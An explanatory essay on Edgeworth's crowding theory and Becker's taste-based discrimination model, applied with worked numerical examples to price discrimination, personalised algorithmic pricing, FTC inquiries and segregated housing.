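# Economic theories of discrimination and algorithmic pricing: Edgeworth, Becker and Phelps

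## What does it mean to charge two groups different prices?

Economic theories of discrimination try to explain why people of different races, sexes or other groups end up with different pay, jobs or prices. Three have shaped the subject. In 1922 the British economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth attributed women's low pay to their exclusion from most trades, which crowded them into the few that remained. Gary Becker, an American economist, argued in 1957 that some people dislike dealing with a group and will give up money to avoid it. Edmund Phelps, also American, described in 1972 how employers who cannot observe a worker's ability rely on the average for the worker's group. All three wrote chiefly about wages, so their reasoning needs some adapting to explain prices. This has become more useful as airlines, lenders, insurers and retailers let software that learns from customer data set their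 prices, because such software can produce a gap between two groups that nobody intended.

### Two meanings of one word

In economics, "price discrimination" is a neutral term for charging buyers different prices for reasons other than the cost of serving them, usually because they are willing to pay different amounts. Cheap student tickets are the usual example. Varian (1987), in *Price Discrimination*, ranks the practice among the most common forms of marketing.

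Discrimination against a group is a separate concept from price discrimination. On the generic definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, it happens when someone suffers a disadvantage because of a trait they have. Hostility is not required. In the entry's example, an employer who mainly wants a full workforce fires a woman because he expects women of her age to be absent after a pregnancy, and this is still sex discrimination.

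Price discrimination and discrimination against a group can each occur without the other. A hotelier who turns away Catholics discriminates against a group without varying prices, and a railway that charges more for a flexible ticket varies its prices without singling out any group. A shop that charges women more than men for the same razor does both.

Price discrimination is also hard to define. Varian points out that charging different prices for the same good is not always discrimination, because a higher price may only cover a higher delivery cost, and that charging everyone the same price can be discrimination when some buyers cost more to reach. He prefers a test from the economist George Stigler, which compares the ratio of price to marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). Stigler's example is a book that sells for $15 in hardback and $5 in paperback, a difference too large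 for the cost of binding to explain. Another economist, Louis Phlips, compares price differences with cost differences instead. If one service costs 20 and sells for 40 while another costs 40 and sells for 60, there is discrimination by Stigler's test but not by Phlips's. Anderson and Renault (2008), in *Price Discrimination*, see no decisive argument for either test. By both tests, an airline that charges the same fare to New York whether passengers start in Paris or fly there first on a connecting flight discriminates against people who live near Paris, since they use one flight and the others use two.

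### How a seller with market power sets a price

A buyer's willingness to pay is the highest price they would accept. It depends partly on their outside option, the best alternative they have if they refuse. Someone who would otherwise pay 30 for a stapler will pay far less if the shop next door sells it for 12. Kallus and Zhou (2020) note in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* that the office-supply chain Staples varied its prices according to whether a competitor had a shop nearby, and that people in rural areas paid more as a result.

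Take a seller with no rivals and one price for everybody. Raising that price by a little earns a little more on every sale the seller keeps, and loses the whole margin on each customer who walks away. The best price is the one at which the gain and the loss balance. Suppose buyers' values run evenly from 0 up to some top value M, and each sale costs c. At a price p, the share of people who buy is (M − p)/M. One more unit on the price therefore gains (M − p)/M and loses (p − c)/M. These are equal when

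p = (M + c)/2,

halfway between the cost and the highest value anyone holds. Anderson and Renault derive the same rule for any straight-line demand curve: if a − bp people buy at price p, the best price is (a + bc)/2b. For demand curves of any shape, the margin as a share of the price equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by one per cent. Buyers who react less to price pay more.

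Now suppose there are two groups and the seller can tell them apart. Group A's values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and group B's from 0 to 80. Each sale costs the seller 20, whoever the buyer is. The seller applies the rule to each group separately.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 0 to 100 | 0 to 80 |
| Cost per sale | 20 | 20 |
| Best price | (100 + 20)/2 = 60 | (80 + 20)/2 = 50 |
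| Share of the group that buys | 40% | 37.5% |
| Profit per member of the group | 16 | 11.25 |
| Consumer surplus per member | 8 | 5.63 |

Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay, and social welfare is consumer surplus plus the seller's profit. The price gap of 10 is price discrimination by both Stigler's test (the ratios of price to cost are 3 and 2.5) and Phlips's. The seller is not prejudiced, since it likes both groups equally and wants only profit. Even so, a member of group A who values the good at 55 does not buy it, but would have as a member of group B.

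The rule gives prices of 60 and 50 regardless of why group A's values are higher, but whether this should trouble anyone depends on the reason. Strack and Yang (2025) make this point in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* about their own model, in which one group has higher values than the other at equal cost. The high-value group may be the rich, in which case the pricing resembles a discount for people with less money. It may equally be the disadvantaged group, whose members will pay more because they have nowhere else to buy.

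Varian lists three conditions a seller must meet to charge different prices. The seller needs some market power, since a seller in a perfectly competitive market has to take the going price. The seller must also be able to sort buyers and to stop those who pay the lower price from reselling to the others. Services are hard to resell, and airlines check the name on the ticket.

### Three degrees

In 1920 the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou set out the standard classification of price discrimination, which is based on how well the seller can tell buyers apart. Under first-degree, or perfect, price discrimination, every unit sells at the most that anyone would pay for it, so buyers keep no surplus. Varian doubts that sellers manage this often, because they rarely know what each buyer would pay and can seldom credibly threaten to walk away from a sale. Haggling over cars or aircraft is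 a crude attempt at perfect price discrimination.

In third-degree price discrimination, a seller sets prices by a trait it can observe, such as age or location, and everyone who shares the trait pays the same price. The base example is one case. Another is the Thalys train from Charleroi to Paris in 2007, on which Anderson and Renault found fares of €41.50 for seniors and €15 for children, compared with a full fare of €59.

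The meaning of second-degree price discrimination has changed. Anderson and Renault explain that Pigou meant a seller who could divide buyers into bands, ranked from the highest willingness to pay to the lowest, which is a rough version of the first degree. Economists now use the term for menus from which buyers choose. For example, on the same train a €20.50 ticket was available to anyone who booked a round trip two weeks ahead and accepted that the ticket could not be changed. This separated leisure travellers from business travellers without the seller having to ask why they were travelling. According to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the names of the three degrees are also in the wrong order.

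Personalised pricing uses data about individuals to set a price for each of them. It falls between third-degree and first-degree price discrimination. The seller still sorts buyers by observable traits, but uses so many traits that each group shrinks towards a single person. Kallus treats it as a form of third-degree discrimination that approaches the first degree, with the remaining gap depending on what the seller cannot learn about each buyer from the data.

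### Pricing by value and pricing by risk

Both groups cost the same to serve in the base example, but in lending and insurance costs often differ between groups, because the main cost of a loan is the risk of default and the main cost of a policy is the claim. Kallus separates value-based pricing, which depends on the buyer's estimated willingness to pay, from risk-based pricing, which depends on the buyer's estimated cost to the seller. By Phlips's test, a lender who charges a risky borrower more by exactly the extra expected loss is not price-discriminating.

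A price usually reflects both the seller's cost and its margin. If each sale to group B in the base example costs 40 instead of 20, the seller's best price for group B becomes (80 + 40)/2 = 60, the same as group A's. But the seller takes a margin of 40 from group A and only 20 from group B. Comparing prices therefore can't show whether the seller treats the two groups equally until someone has measured the costs.

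In lending, a bank typically starts with a rate based on credit risk, which its staff may then reduce. Strack and Yang cite the US consumer finance regulator's investigation of Wells Fargo, which examined "statistically significant disparities" in how often female and Black applicants received such reductions, worth 0.25 to 0.75 per cent in interest. The complaint concerned these discretionary reductions, not the risk-based rate.

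### What a pricing algorithm does

Most automated pricing follows the same two steps as the seller above, but with estimates in place of known values. In the pipeline that Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) describe in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, a model is first trained on past sales to estimate how demand responds to price for each kind of customer. An optimiser then treats these estimates as correct and picks the price with the highest expected profit. For two groups with straight-line demand, the second step in their model is the monopolist's rule.

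In the base example, suppose the sales records show that half of group A's customers and three in eight of group B's bought at a price of 50. The software estimates demand on the assumption that everyone would take the good if it were free and that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Demand then reaches zero at a price of 100 for group A and 80 for group B, and the software sets prices of 60 and 50. But if the sample from group B were small and, by luck, half of those customers had bought too, the software would also charge group B 60, which is 10 more than the seller's true best price for that group. Kallus treats such mistakes as a separate fairness problem, since a model may predict one group's demand less accurately than another's and so misprice that group more often.

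In the first step, lenders and insurers predict default or claims as well as demand. The objective in the second step can also differ. A health agency pricing vaccines or bed nets might choose prices that get them to as many people as possible within a budget, and the same predictions would then lead to different prices.

Elmachtoub and colleagues give two recent cases that drew public attention to the practice. US lawmakers criticised Delta Air Lines because they feared its planned AI tools could raise each fare to the passenger's "pain point". Delta assured them that it would not personalise fares with AI. Field experiments on the grocery platform Instacart showed that customers could see different prices for the same product from the same shop at the same time.

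The fullest official account of the data behind such tools comes from the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition. In July 2024 it demanded documents from companies that sell pricing tools to other businesses, and in January 2025 its staff summarised what they had learned so far in FTC (2025). The information falls into roughly three kinds:

- Some tools record behaviour directly: which device and browser a shopper uses, the language setting, how far they scroll, whether they finish a video.
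- Others infer things from that behaviour. Sorting a page from the lowest price upwards might suggest a tight budget, and choosing fast delivery for infant formula might mark out a rushed parent who is less sensitive to price.
- Retailers can add what they already hold, such as past purchases, gender or birthday, along with records from loyalty schemes and data brokers.

Intermediaries can then join these into a profile of one person, estimate that person's price sensitivity, and use the estimate to produce a price, a discount or a quote. The personalised part is often the discount. In one of the staff's illustrations, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway.

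This evidence is thinner than the headlines about it suggested. FTC staff worked from the documents of six firms (Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey), which together had at least 250 clients. The illustrations are hypothetical because the FTC may not reveal trade secrets. Some of the firms denied that their tools set individual prices, and the staff drew no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law. Several firms claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent, but these firms sell the tools. The FTC released the summaries on a 3–2 vote. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, fairly described them as early impressions and hypothetical cases rather than robust findings, and objected to their publication.

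In May 2026 the National Consumers League and other advocates were still asking the FTC to release the full results (NCL, 2026). That October the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, opened a second inquiry, aimed at the companies that set the prices, and ordered nine of them to explain their use of personalised pricing (FTC, 2026). *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) names Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. Their answers should show much more about what sellers do than the 2025 summaries did.

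### Treatment and impact

Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact in cases like these. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Philosophers make much the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of indirect discrimination is an employer who never considers race but hires only people with a high-school diploma, in a place where fewer Black people than white people have finished high school.

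If groups A and B are men and women, a seller who looks up a customer's sex and charges 60 or 50 accordingly engages in disparate treatment. A seller who never records sex may charge nearly the same prices by using postcode or browsing history as a proxy, if those variables carry the same information. Kallus mentions that the test-preparation company Princeton Review set prices by zip code, so Asian customers faced higher prices. A language setting of the kind the FTC's staff describe could easily be a proxy too.

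Strack and Yang formalize the second idea by requiring that, among customers who cost the same to serve, both groups face the same distribution of prices. The base example violates this condition. The variation in which group B costs 40 to serve satisfies it, even though the seller's margin is twice as large on group A as on group B, because the condition compares only customers with equal costs.

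Neither legal idea explains where a price gap comes from, and the base example explains it only partly, because it takes the two ranges of values as given. Group A might pay more because something keeps its members away from other sellers, as Edgeworth's women were kept from other trades. The seller might dislike serving them and want compensation for it, as in Becker. Or the seller might not know what each customer would pay and guess from the group, as Phelps's employers do with ability. A customer who sees only the prices of 60 and 50 cannot tell whether exclusion, dislike or inference caused the difference.

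## What did Edgeworth argue, and what does crowding imply for prices?

Edgeworth wrote about women's pay on and off from the 1870s, but he set out his own position only in two late papers. The first, "Equal Pay to Men and Women for Equal Work", was his September 1922 speech as president of the economics section of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. It appears with that year's other speeches in Sherrington, Hardy and colleagues' *The Advancement of Science* (1922). The sequel is *Women's Wages in Relation to Economic Welfare* (1923). During the First World War many British women had done jobs that employers used to keep for men, and unions, ministers and economists were still arguing about what those women should earn when Edgeworth wrote these papers. Henderson (1992), in *Equal Pay vs. Equal Job Opportunity for Women*, dates the British debate from 1891 to 1923, so Edgeworth's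 two papers came near its end.

### What he meant by equal pay

Edgeworth defined equal pay for equal work using a government committee's phrase, pay in proportion to efficient output, and added the condition that workers be equally free to choose their work and train for it. He did not mean that men and women should take home the same amount. Carrying silver is no harder than carrying the same weight of lead, though one load may be worth more to the customer. Suppose custom reserves the silver for people with a trait unrelated to speed or reliability. Edgeworth held that the two groups of carriers then do not receive equal pay for equal work, even if each earns exactly what its service is worth.

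Perfect competition would satisfy both conditions, so Edgeworth restated the question as whether there should be perfect competition between the sexes. He cited a clear breach of the rule from the suffragist leader Millicent Fawcett. A Mrs Jones braided tunics for a firm of outfitters while her husband was ill and passed the work off as his. After he died and the firm knew she was doing the braiding, it cut the price to two-thirds of what it had paid before.

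### How women came to be crowded

Edgeworth held the male trade unions "largely responsible for that crowding of women into a comparatively few occupations", and thought everyone recognised crowding as a main cause of women's low wages. Unions seldom had to ban women outright. Men said that women could not set or tune their machines, but nobody had given women the chance to learn. Unions could also threaten employers, and London printing houses did not dare put women on certain machines unless they were ready for a long and costly fight.

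Custom helped keep women out of some occupations. When a witness before the Labour Commission was asked what was unwomanly about steering a barge, he answered that the work was entirely unfit for women and that their doing it reduced men's wages.

Little of this was new, as Edgeworth acknowledged. In his notes he names John Stuart Mill as the economist whom many others had followed in observing the crowding, and the printing houses and the untaught machine-setters both come from Fawcett. Later writers often credit Fawcett and Edgeworth together, as *Thinking about Occupational Sex-Typing* does. In *Sentiment and Prejudice*, a historical study of Edgeworth's writing on women's wages, Chassonnery-Zaïgouche and Cot (2021) find that political economists already cited crowding repeatedly in the 1890s. They see his originality in his argument that prejudice has material effects only if somebody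 holds monopoly power. In 1904 he had listed four such powers in the printing trades: men's physical strength, custom, factory laws and the unions.

A hypothetical example shows how exclusion lowers a wage. There are three trades, and the last worker hired in each adds 100 minus the number employed in that trade. Sixty men and sixty women want jobs, all are equally good at the work, and employers compete to hire them.

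1. With free choice, forty people go into each trade. The last worker adds 60, and everyone earns 60.
2. The men's unions close two of the trades to women, so all sixty women look for work in the third.
3. The last woman hired there adds only 40, and competition sets the wage for all sixty at 40.
4. The men spread over the other two trades, thirty in each, and earn 70.

Employers in the women's trade need not dislike women. Each pays what the last worker adds and would lose money by paying more. They also comply with a rule of equal pay for the same job, because everyone in that trade earns 40. Crowding reduces output from 9,600 to 9,300, because the women would add more in the trades that are closed to them. Edgeworth wrote that crowding appears, at first sight, to be a flagrant violation of the free competition that maximizes production.

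One objection is that an employer in a men's trade could replace a man paid 70 with an equally good woman paid 40 and keep the difference. The Swedish economist Gustav Cassel argued that if women's work were not inferior, it was hard to see why employers did not hire more women in place of higher-paid men. Edgeworth agreed that this would be true under perfect competition, but he thought competition was imperfect because men had organised better than women and pressed employers harder.

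He added that giving in to the men probably cost an employer little, because a firm loses very little by departing slightly from its best choice. The monopolist in the base example makes 16 per member of group A at its best price of 60 and 15.96 at a price of 62. I think this argument supports less than he supposed, since it covers only small departures. In the three trades, each man hired in place of a woman costs the firm 30, and only a serious threat would make employers accept that for long.

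### His doubts about equal pay

Chassonnery-Zaïgouche and Cot found that newspapers disagreed about what Edgeworth had said at Hull. The *Evening News* reported that he thought equal pay unfair to men, while the *Aberdeen Free Press* reported that he favoured it. Both reports had some basis, because he wanted women to be free to compete for any job but heavily qualified this advice.

Edgeworth feared what he called the degradation of labour. If desperate workers competed without limit for jobs with short-sighted employers, wages might fall so far that industry broke down. He expected women to speed this up because they could live on less, often had help from their families, and were not used to holding out for a wage that would support a household. In the 1923 paper he allowed that the barriers against women seemed to serve a purpose by preventing a ruinous rush to replace well-paid men with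 cheap female labour.

Edgeworth also believed that most men supported a family and most women did not, so it seemed fair to him for men to have some advantage. A survey of 2,830 working women by the Fabian Women's Group found that about half supported somebody else at least in part, while the social investigator Seebohm Rowntree put the share at 12.06 per cent. Edgeworth sided with Rowntree. The historian Michèle Pujol later objected that Rowntree had assigned dependants to women according to their wage level, whereas the Fabians had asked them.

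To get round this difficulty, Eleanor Rathbone, who campaigned for family allowances, wanted the state to pay for children directly. As Conversable Economist's *Equal Pay for Equal Work Rathbone and Fawcett in 1918* (2018) recounts, she accepted that men earned more because many provided for families, but pointed out that families differ in size and that some men passed on little of their pay. Edgeworth thought state payments would cost too much and weaken men's incentive to work, and he preferred voluntary funds run by the unions.

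Edgeworth also expected men to earn more on average even with every barrier gone, but he inferred this from "general impressions and ordinary experience", which is weak evidence. He cited an Australian ruling that set pay at a shilling an hour for picking fruit, which mostly men did, and ninepence for work in the packing sheds, which men hardly ever did. He thought these rates were roughly right, but crowding would produce the same pattern. He also thought an employer might reasonably value a woman less for identical work, because women tended to leave when they married. Such an employer judges one worker by the average of her group, the kind of reasoning that Phelps turned into a theory fifty years later.

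Edgeworth's doubts went back to 1881, when he treated happiness as something that could be measured and added up, and supposed that men had a greater capacity for it than women. He called the result an "aristocracy of sex". By 1923 he no longer relied on this supposed difference. He reasoned that if women tire sooner, total fatigue is least when men do more of the work, but it does not follow that men should consume more. He concluded that anyone hesitating between exclusion and free competition should give women the benefit of the doubt. Chassonnery-Zaïgouche and Cot read this as an updated version of his early utilitarianism that still assumes inequality. The crowding mechanism does not depend on these assumptions and works just as well when the two groups are identical.

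### What he wrote about monopoly prices

Edgeworth wrote separately about how a monopolist sets prices and what happens when the government taxes it, and he collected this work in *Papers Relating to Political Economy* (1925). His summary of a 1911 essay describes the possibility that adding some monopolistic price discrimination to a competitive market might benefit both consumers and producers. He called the question "dialectical" and the result theoretical, so he was not recommending the practice. Another essay applies mathematics to discrimination in railway rates.

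Edgeworth's most surprising result, from 1897, was that a tax on one of a monopolist's products can lower the price of all of them. For example, a railway taxed on each first-class ticket might cut both its first-class and second-class fares. The American economist Edwin Seligman joked that this would be a boon to weary treasury secretaries, and Edgeworth replied in 1899 by defending the mathematics.

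Armstrong and Vickers (2023), in *Multiproduct Cost Passthrough*, explain how a tax can lower prices. A tax makes the seller want to sell less of the taxed product. If its other product is a substitute, the seller wants to sell more of that one, which pushes prices down, sometimes by enough to outweigh the effect of the tax. In one of their examples, scaled up by 100, every buyer values the first product at 100, while values for the second are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The second product costs nothing to supply. The seller always charges 100 for the first product and charges 100 minus half the first product's cost for the second. If the first product's cost rises from 0 to 40, the price of the second falls from 100 to 80, and no buyer pays more.

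Edgeworth's paradox can occur only when a monopolist sells at least two products that are substitutes. It cannot occur when demand curves are straight lines and each unit costs the same to supply, because the seller then follows the halfway rule for each product. Buyers can gain from a monopolist's adjustments, but the paradox gives no reason to expect this in general, and it has nothing to do with groups that sellers refuse to serve.

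### Crowded buyers: a reconstruction

Edgeworth did not apply crowding to customers, so the price version is a reconstruction. In it, the excluded group buys from a few sellers, just as the women in Edgeworth's argument sold their labour in a few trades.

Crowding does not affect prices in quite the same way as wages. Sixty women in one trade lower the wage because each extra worker adds less than the last. Extra customers raise a price in the same way only if the sellers have limited stock or rising costs. A shop that can order as much as it likes at 20 a unit will order more, and if enough such shops compete, the price stays close to 20 however many customers arrive. For goods like these, exclusion can raise the price a group faces only by leaving it with fewer competing sellers.

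The usual model of a few sellers comes from the French economist Augustin Cournot. Each seller decides how much to bring to market, taking the others' quantities as given, and the price settles where everything sells. Let buyers' values run evenly from 0 to 100 and let each sale cost 20. Out of every hundred buyers, Q = 100 − p buy at price p. If a seller brings one more unit, it gains the margin, 80 − Q, and loses 1 on each of the q units it already sells, because the price drops by 1. At its best quantity these are equal, so q = 80 − Q. With n equal sellers Q is nq, which gives q = 80/(n + 1) and

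p = (100 + 20n)/(n + 1).

| Sellers open to the group | Price | Share of the group that buys | Consumer surplus per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28 | 72% | 25.92 |
| 3 | 40 | 60% | 18 |
| 1 | 60 | 40% | 8 |

Suppose two groups have the same tastes and cost the same to serve, but one can buy from nine sellers and the other from only three. Those three either serve only the second group or can charge the two groups different prices. The second group pays 40 instead of 28 and loses nearly a third of its consumer surplus, although none of the three sellers dislikes it. Group A paid more in the base example because its members valued the good more, but here both groups value it equally, so the whole price gap comes from the difference in their outside options.

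A pricing algorithm could reproduce this gap without any record of the exclusion. The seller's sales data would show that members of the second group are less likely to leave when the price rises, so the software would recommend a higher price for them. The rural customers who paid more at Staples because no competitor was nearby were in a similar position, though nobody had excluded them. Some studies of mortgage lending also attribute part of the gap between groups to weak outside options.

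The figures depend on how sellers compete, and Edgeworth, who disagreed with Cournot on an essential point of monopoly theory, would probably have rejected them. The Harvard Crimson's *Professor Edgeworth's Lecture* (1902) reports his view that, if a monopolist controlled every industry, makers of rival goods might fight endless price wars, and prices "would not even be seeking their level". If instead sellers undercut each other on price and never run out of stock, two of them are enough to bring the price down to 20, and exclusion costs the group nothing until only one seller is left.

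### The case of segregated housing

Housing is the closest consumer parallel to Edgeworth's case, because the supply of houses changes slowly and crowding can raise prices even when landlords compete. In the first half of the twentieth century, white owners in many American cities signed covenants not to sell or let to Black people, and courts enforced these covenants until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1948. Meanwhile, Black families were moving to northern cities in large numbers. Robert Weaver, an economist who later ran federal housing policy, argued in the 1940s that confining these families to a few districts made them pay more for worse homes.

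Suppose a city has 120 identical houses and 200 households, half Black and half white. Within each group, the values households place on a house are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In an open market, the 120 households with the highest values get the houses and the price is 40. If covenants restrict Black households to 30 of the houses, the price rises to 70 for them and falls to 10 for white households. Even unprejudiced landlords in the Black district would charge 70, because that is the market price there.

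The historical evidence fits the crowding argument fairly well. Akbar, Li, Shertzer and Walsh (2019) matched addresses across pre-war censuses and found that rents rose by roughly 50 per cent in a decade on blocks that went from all white to majority Black. Some landlords may have been charging extra for tenants they disliked, so high rents alone do not prove crowding. Cutler, Glaeser and Vigdor (1999) offer a sharper test. Black families should pay more for similar housing if whites collectively keep them out, whereas whites should pay extra to live among other whites if they merely prefer white neighbours. Their price data point to collective exclusion in the mid-twentieth century and to white preferences by 1990.

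### Why don't new sellers arrive?

Cassel's objection applies to prices too. If a group pays 40 for something that costs 20, somebody should want to open a fourth shop.

Those who enforce an exclusion can sometimes stop newcomers too, as Edgeworth argued about the unions. For example, a developer who wanted to house Black families in a white district had to overcome the covenants and the neighbours' opposition.

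A group's small size can also keep new shops from opening. Suppose a shop costs 600 a year to keep open, and the majority's shops refuse to serve the group, which has to rely on shops of its own. A majority of 1,000 customers supports nine shops, each making 640 before that cost, because with a tenth shop each would make only about 530. An excluded group of 200 supports three shops, each making 800. With a fourth, each would make 512, so nobody opens it, and the price stays at 40 even though nothing bars new shops. If the excluded group also had 1,000 members, it would attract nine shops and pay 28. On this account, exclusion raises prices most for small minorities.

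The majority's shops have already paid their fixed costs of 600, and any one of them could make an extra 512 a year by serving the group, so fixed costs do not explain why they keep refusing. A boycott would explain it, since a shop that lost all its other customers would give up 640 to gain 512. Without a boycott or some other threat, the owner must be choosing to forgo 512 a year, and Becker's discrimination coefficient measures how much money a person will give up in this way.

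## What does Becker's theory of prejudice predict about prices?

A shopkeeper who gives up 512 a year rather than serve a group has what Gary Becker called a taste for discrimination. Becker developed the idea in his doctoral thesis, which became *The Economics of Discrimination* in 1957. Economists then hardly wrote about race. According to a Macmillan textbook, Becker recalled that when he gave a talk on the thesis at Harvard in 1955, the audience had expected to hear about price discrimination.

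Becker's book is mostly about wages. It has chapters on prejudiced employers, employees, consumers and governments, but none on sellers who are prejudiced against their customers. His own claims about prices concern prejudiced consumers. The account of prejudiced sellers below is a reconstruction based on his reasoning about employers.

### The discrimination coefficient

Becker represented an employer's dislike of a group of workers with a discrimination coefficient d. The employer treats a disliked worker's wage w as if it were w(1 + d). If the wage is 10 and d is 0.1, the employer will pay up to 11 for an equally good worker from the favoured group. Lang and Lehmann (2012), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, note that economists since the early 1970s have usually added d as a fixed sum instead of a percentage, and the other examples here do the same.

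| Who is prejudiced | What they act on | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A wage of w feels like w + d | Lower wages for the disliked group |
| Fellow worker | A wage of w feels like w − d | Extra pay for mixing, or separate workplaces |
| Customer | A price of p feels like p + d | Lower prices for disliked sellers |
| Seller (reconstruction) | A cost of c feels like c + d | Higher prices for the disliked group |

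In his *Nobel Lecture*, Becker (1993) explained that firms' prejudice can be measured by the profits they forgo, workers' by the wages they forgo, and consumers' by the higher prices they pay to avoid a group's products. He admitted that researchers rarely have such figures and usually compare the earnings of similar people instead.

Workers' prejudice can affect prices too. If a shop's staff want 10 extra for every sale to a group they dislike, the cost of each such sale rises from 20 to 30, even for an unprejudiced owner. The owner can avoid this by hiring staff who don't mind serving that group.

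Becker took these tastes as given and left their causes to psychologists and sociologists. Goldin (2014), in *A Pollution Theory of Discrimination*, offers an explanation for why men resist female colleagues. When a fire department hires a woman, outsiders cannot see whether she passed the same test as the men, so they may conclude that the job now needs less strength. To protect their prestige, the men oppose hiring women, even if they have nothing against them.

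### A seller who dislikes some of its buyers

Suppose a monopolist serves a majority and a minority. In both groups, willingness to pay is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each sale costs the seller 20. The seller dislikes serving the minority as much as if each sale to them cost an extra 10.

When a price p drives a minority buyer away, the seller loses a margin of p − 20 but is spared 10 of displeasure, so it acts as if each sale cost 30. The halfway rule then gives

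p = (100 + 20 + 10)/2 = 65.

The majority pays 60. At a price of 65, 35 per cent of the minority buy and the seller makes 45 on each sale, or 15.75 per minority member. At 60, the seller would make 16 per member.

| Discrimination coefficient | Price to the minority | Share that buys | Money profit per member | Consumer surplus per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40% | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 65 | 35% | 15.75 | 6.13 |
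| 20 | 70 | 30% | 15 | 4.50 |
| 40 | 80 | 20% | 12 | 2 |
| 80 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* describes the same double cost in hiring, where the Black worker earns less and the employer pays more for white staff. The two costs can be very unequal. With a coefficient of 10, each member of the minority loses about 1.87 in consumer surplus while the seller loses 0.25. Edgeworth's remark that a firm loses little by departing slightly from its best choice applies here. The seller's loss grows with the square of the coefficient d, so mild prejudice costs the seller far less than strong prejudice. At a coefficient of 80, the price is so high that nobody in the minority buys, which amounts to a refusal to serve them.

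A price of 65 does not prove prejudice, because an unprejudiced seller would also charge 65 if each sale to the minority cost 30, or if the minority's values ran up to 110. For mortgage lending, Becker suggested looking at profits. Banks that discriminate should earn more on their loans to minority borrowers, because they reject marginal minority applicants but would accept equally marginal white ones. In the example, the seller makes 45 on a sale to the minority and only 40 on a sale to the majority. But a seller with market power also earns more from any group that values the good more, as the unprejudiced seller did from group A in the base example. Becker's test is therefore most informative where competition has removed most of the ordinary markup. Field experiments, in which testers from different groups approach real sellers, are another way to investigate whether sellers are prejudiced.

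Pricing software that maximises money profit has no d in its objective, so it would charge both groups 60. If its developers instead trained it to copy a prejudiced manager's past prices, it would charge the minority 65.

### Why competition should remove the gap

Now suppose many sellers compete on price and each can supply as much as customers want at a cost of 20 a unit. A prejudiced seller will not serve the minority for less than 30, because at any lower price the sale feels like a loss. An unprejudiced seller will accept 20. The minority buys from the unprejudiced seller and pays what the majority pays.

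This requires at least two unprejudiced sellers, or one seller who faces the threat that another will enter. A lone unprejudiced seller would charge just under 30 and keep the difference.

Adding sellers does not close the price gap between the two groups if all the sellers share the prejudice. In Cournot's model from the previous section, a dislike of 10 shared by all n sellers raises the minority's price to (100 + 30n)/(n + 1). The gap is 5 with one seller, 7.5 with three and 9 with nine. More competition lowers both prices, but sellers pass more of the dislike on to the minority.

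Prejudiced sellers can also stay in business. When the price and the cost are both 20, a shop that turns the minority away loses no profit and can keep serving the majority. Prejudiced employers are at greater risk, because their goods cost more to make if they hire white workers at a higher wage than equally good Black workers would accept. The Open University explains in its course material how new firms that do not discriminate would then push down the price of the product until the discriminators had to close.

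### Which seller sets the gap

Some minority customers must buy from prejudiced sellers if unprejudiced sellers cannot serve them all. For example, suppose a hundred small shops can each serve ten customers at a cost of 20 per customer. There are 1,000 customers, and those in the majority pay 20. Twenty owners have no prejudice, twenty have a coefficient of 5, and sixty have a coefficient of 30.

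1. If the minority has 150 members, fifteen shops are enough. All fifteen can be unprejudiced, so the minority pays 20.
2. If it has 300 members, it needs thirty shops, and ten of their owners must have a coefficient of 5. These owners will not serve the minority for less than 25.
3. The unprejudiced shops are full, so they have no reason to charge less than 25 either. Every member of the minority pays 25.

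The gap of 5 equals the coefficient of the marginal discriminator, the most prejudiced owner who still deals with the minority. The average coefficient among all owners is 19, but it does not affect the price. If the sixty most hostile owners became twice as hostile, the minority would still pay 25 because it never buys from them. It would pay more if the mildly prejudiced owners became more hostile.

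Charles and Guryan (2007), in *Prejudice and The Economics of Discrimination*, derive the same results for wages and found no earlier test of them in the fifty years since Becker's book. They measured white Americans' prejudice in each state from survey questions, such as whether people would vote for a Black president, and compared it with the gap between Black and white men's wages. They used the Black share of the workforce to approximate the marginal discriminator, so in a state where 10 per cent of workers are Black, this is the white person at the tenth percentile of prejudice. The wage gap was wider where this person was more prejudiced, and the attitudes of the most prejudiced people made no difference. In the published version, Charles and Guryan (2008), *Prejudice and Wages*, they attribute about a quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice.

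This is good support for Becker, though the evidence compares states, which may differ in other ways. Lang and Lehmann doubt that the theory fits changes over time, because surveys show prejudice falling fairly steadily since the 1950s while the wage gap narrowed unevenly. Charles and Guryan have replied that the marginal employer's prejudice is the relevant one, and that survey answers rank people by prejudice without showing how much more prejudiced one person is than another.

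In the example, a larger minority pays a higher price because it has to deal with more hostile sellers. The account of fixed costs in the previous section implied instead that small minorities pay most, because they support few shops of their own. In Charles and Guryan's data, Black workers earned relatively less in states where they made up more of the population, which fits the example. Becker thought a minority's larger size could both increase and reduce its losses from discrimination. He thought Black Americans lost a great deal partly because they were too few to supply all the skills that firms employing only Black workers would need.

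### Arrow's objection

In the second case above, unprejudiced shops make 5 on every minority customer and nothing on anyone else. They should want to expand, or similar shops should want to open, until the minority pays 20 again. The American economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument about employers and concluded that Becker's model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain". His earlier paper, *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (1971), works through a simple version in which firms end up segregated and pay everyone the same. He thought the segregation matched what people saw in America but the equal wages did not.

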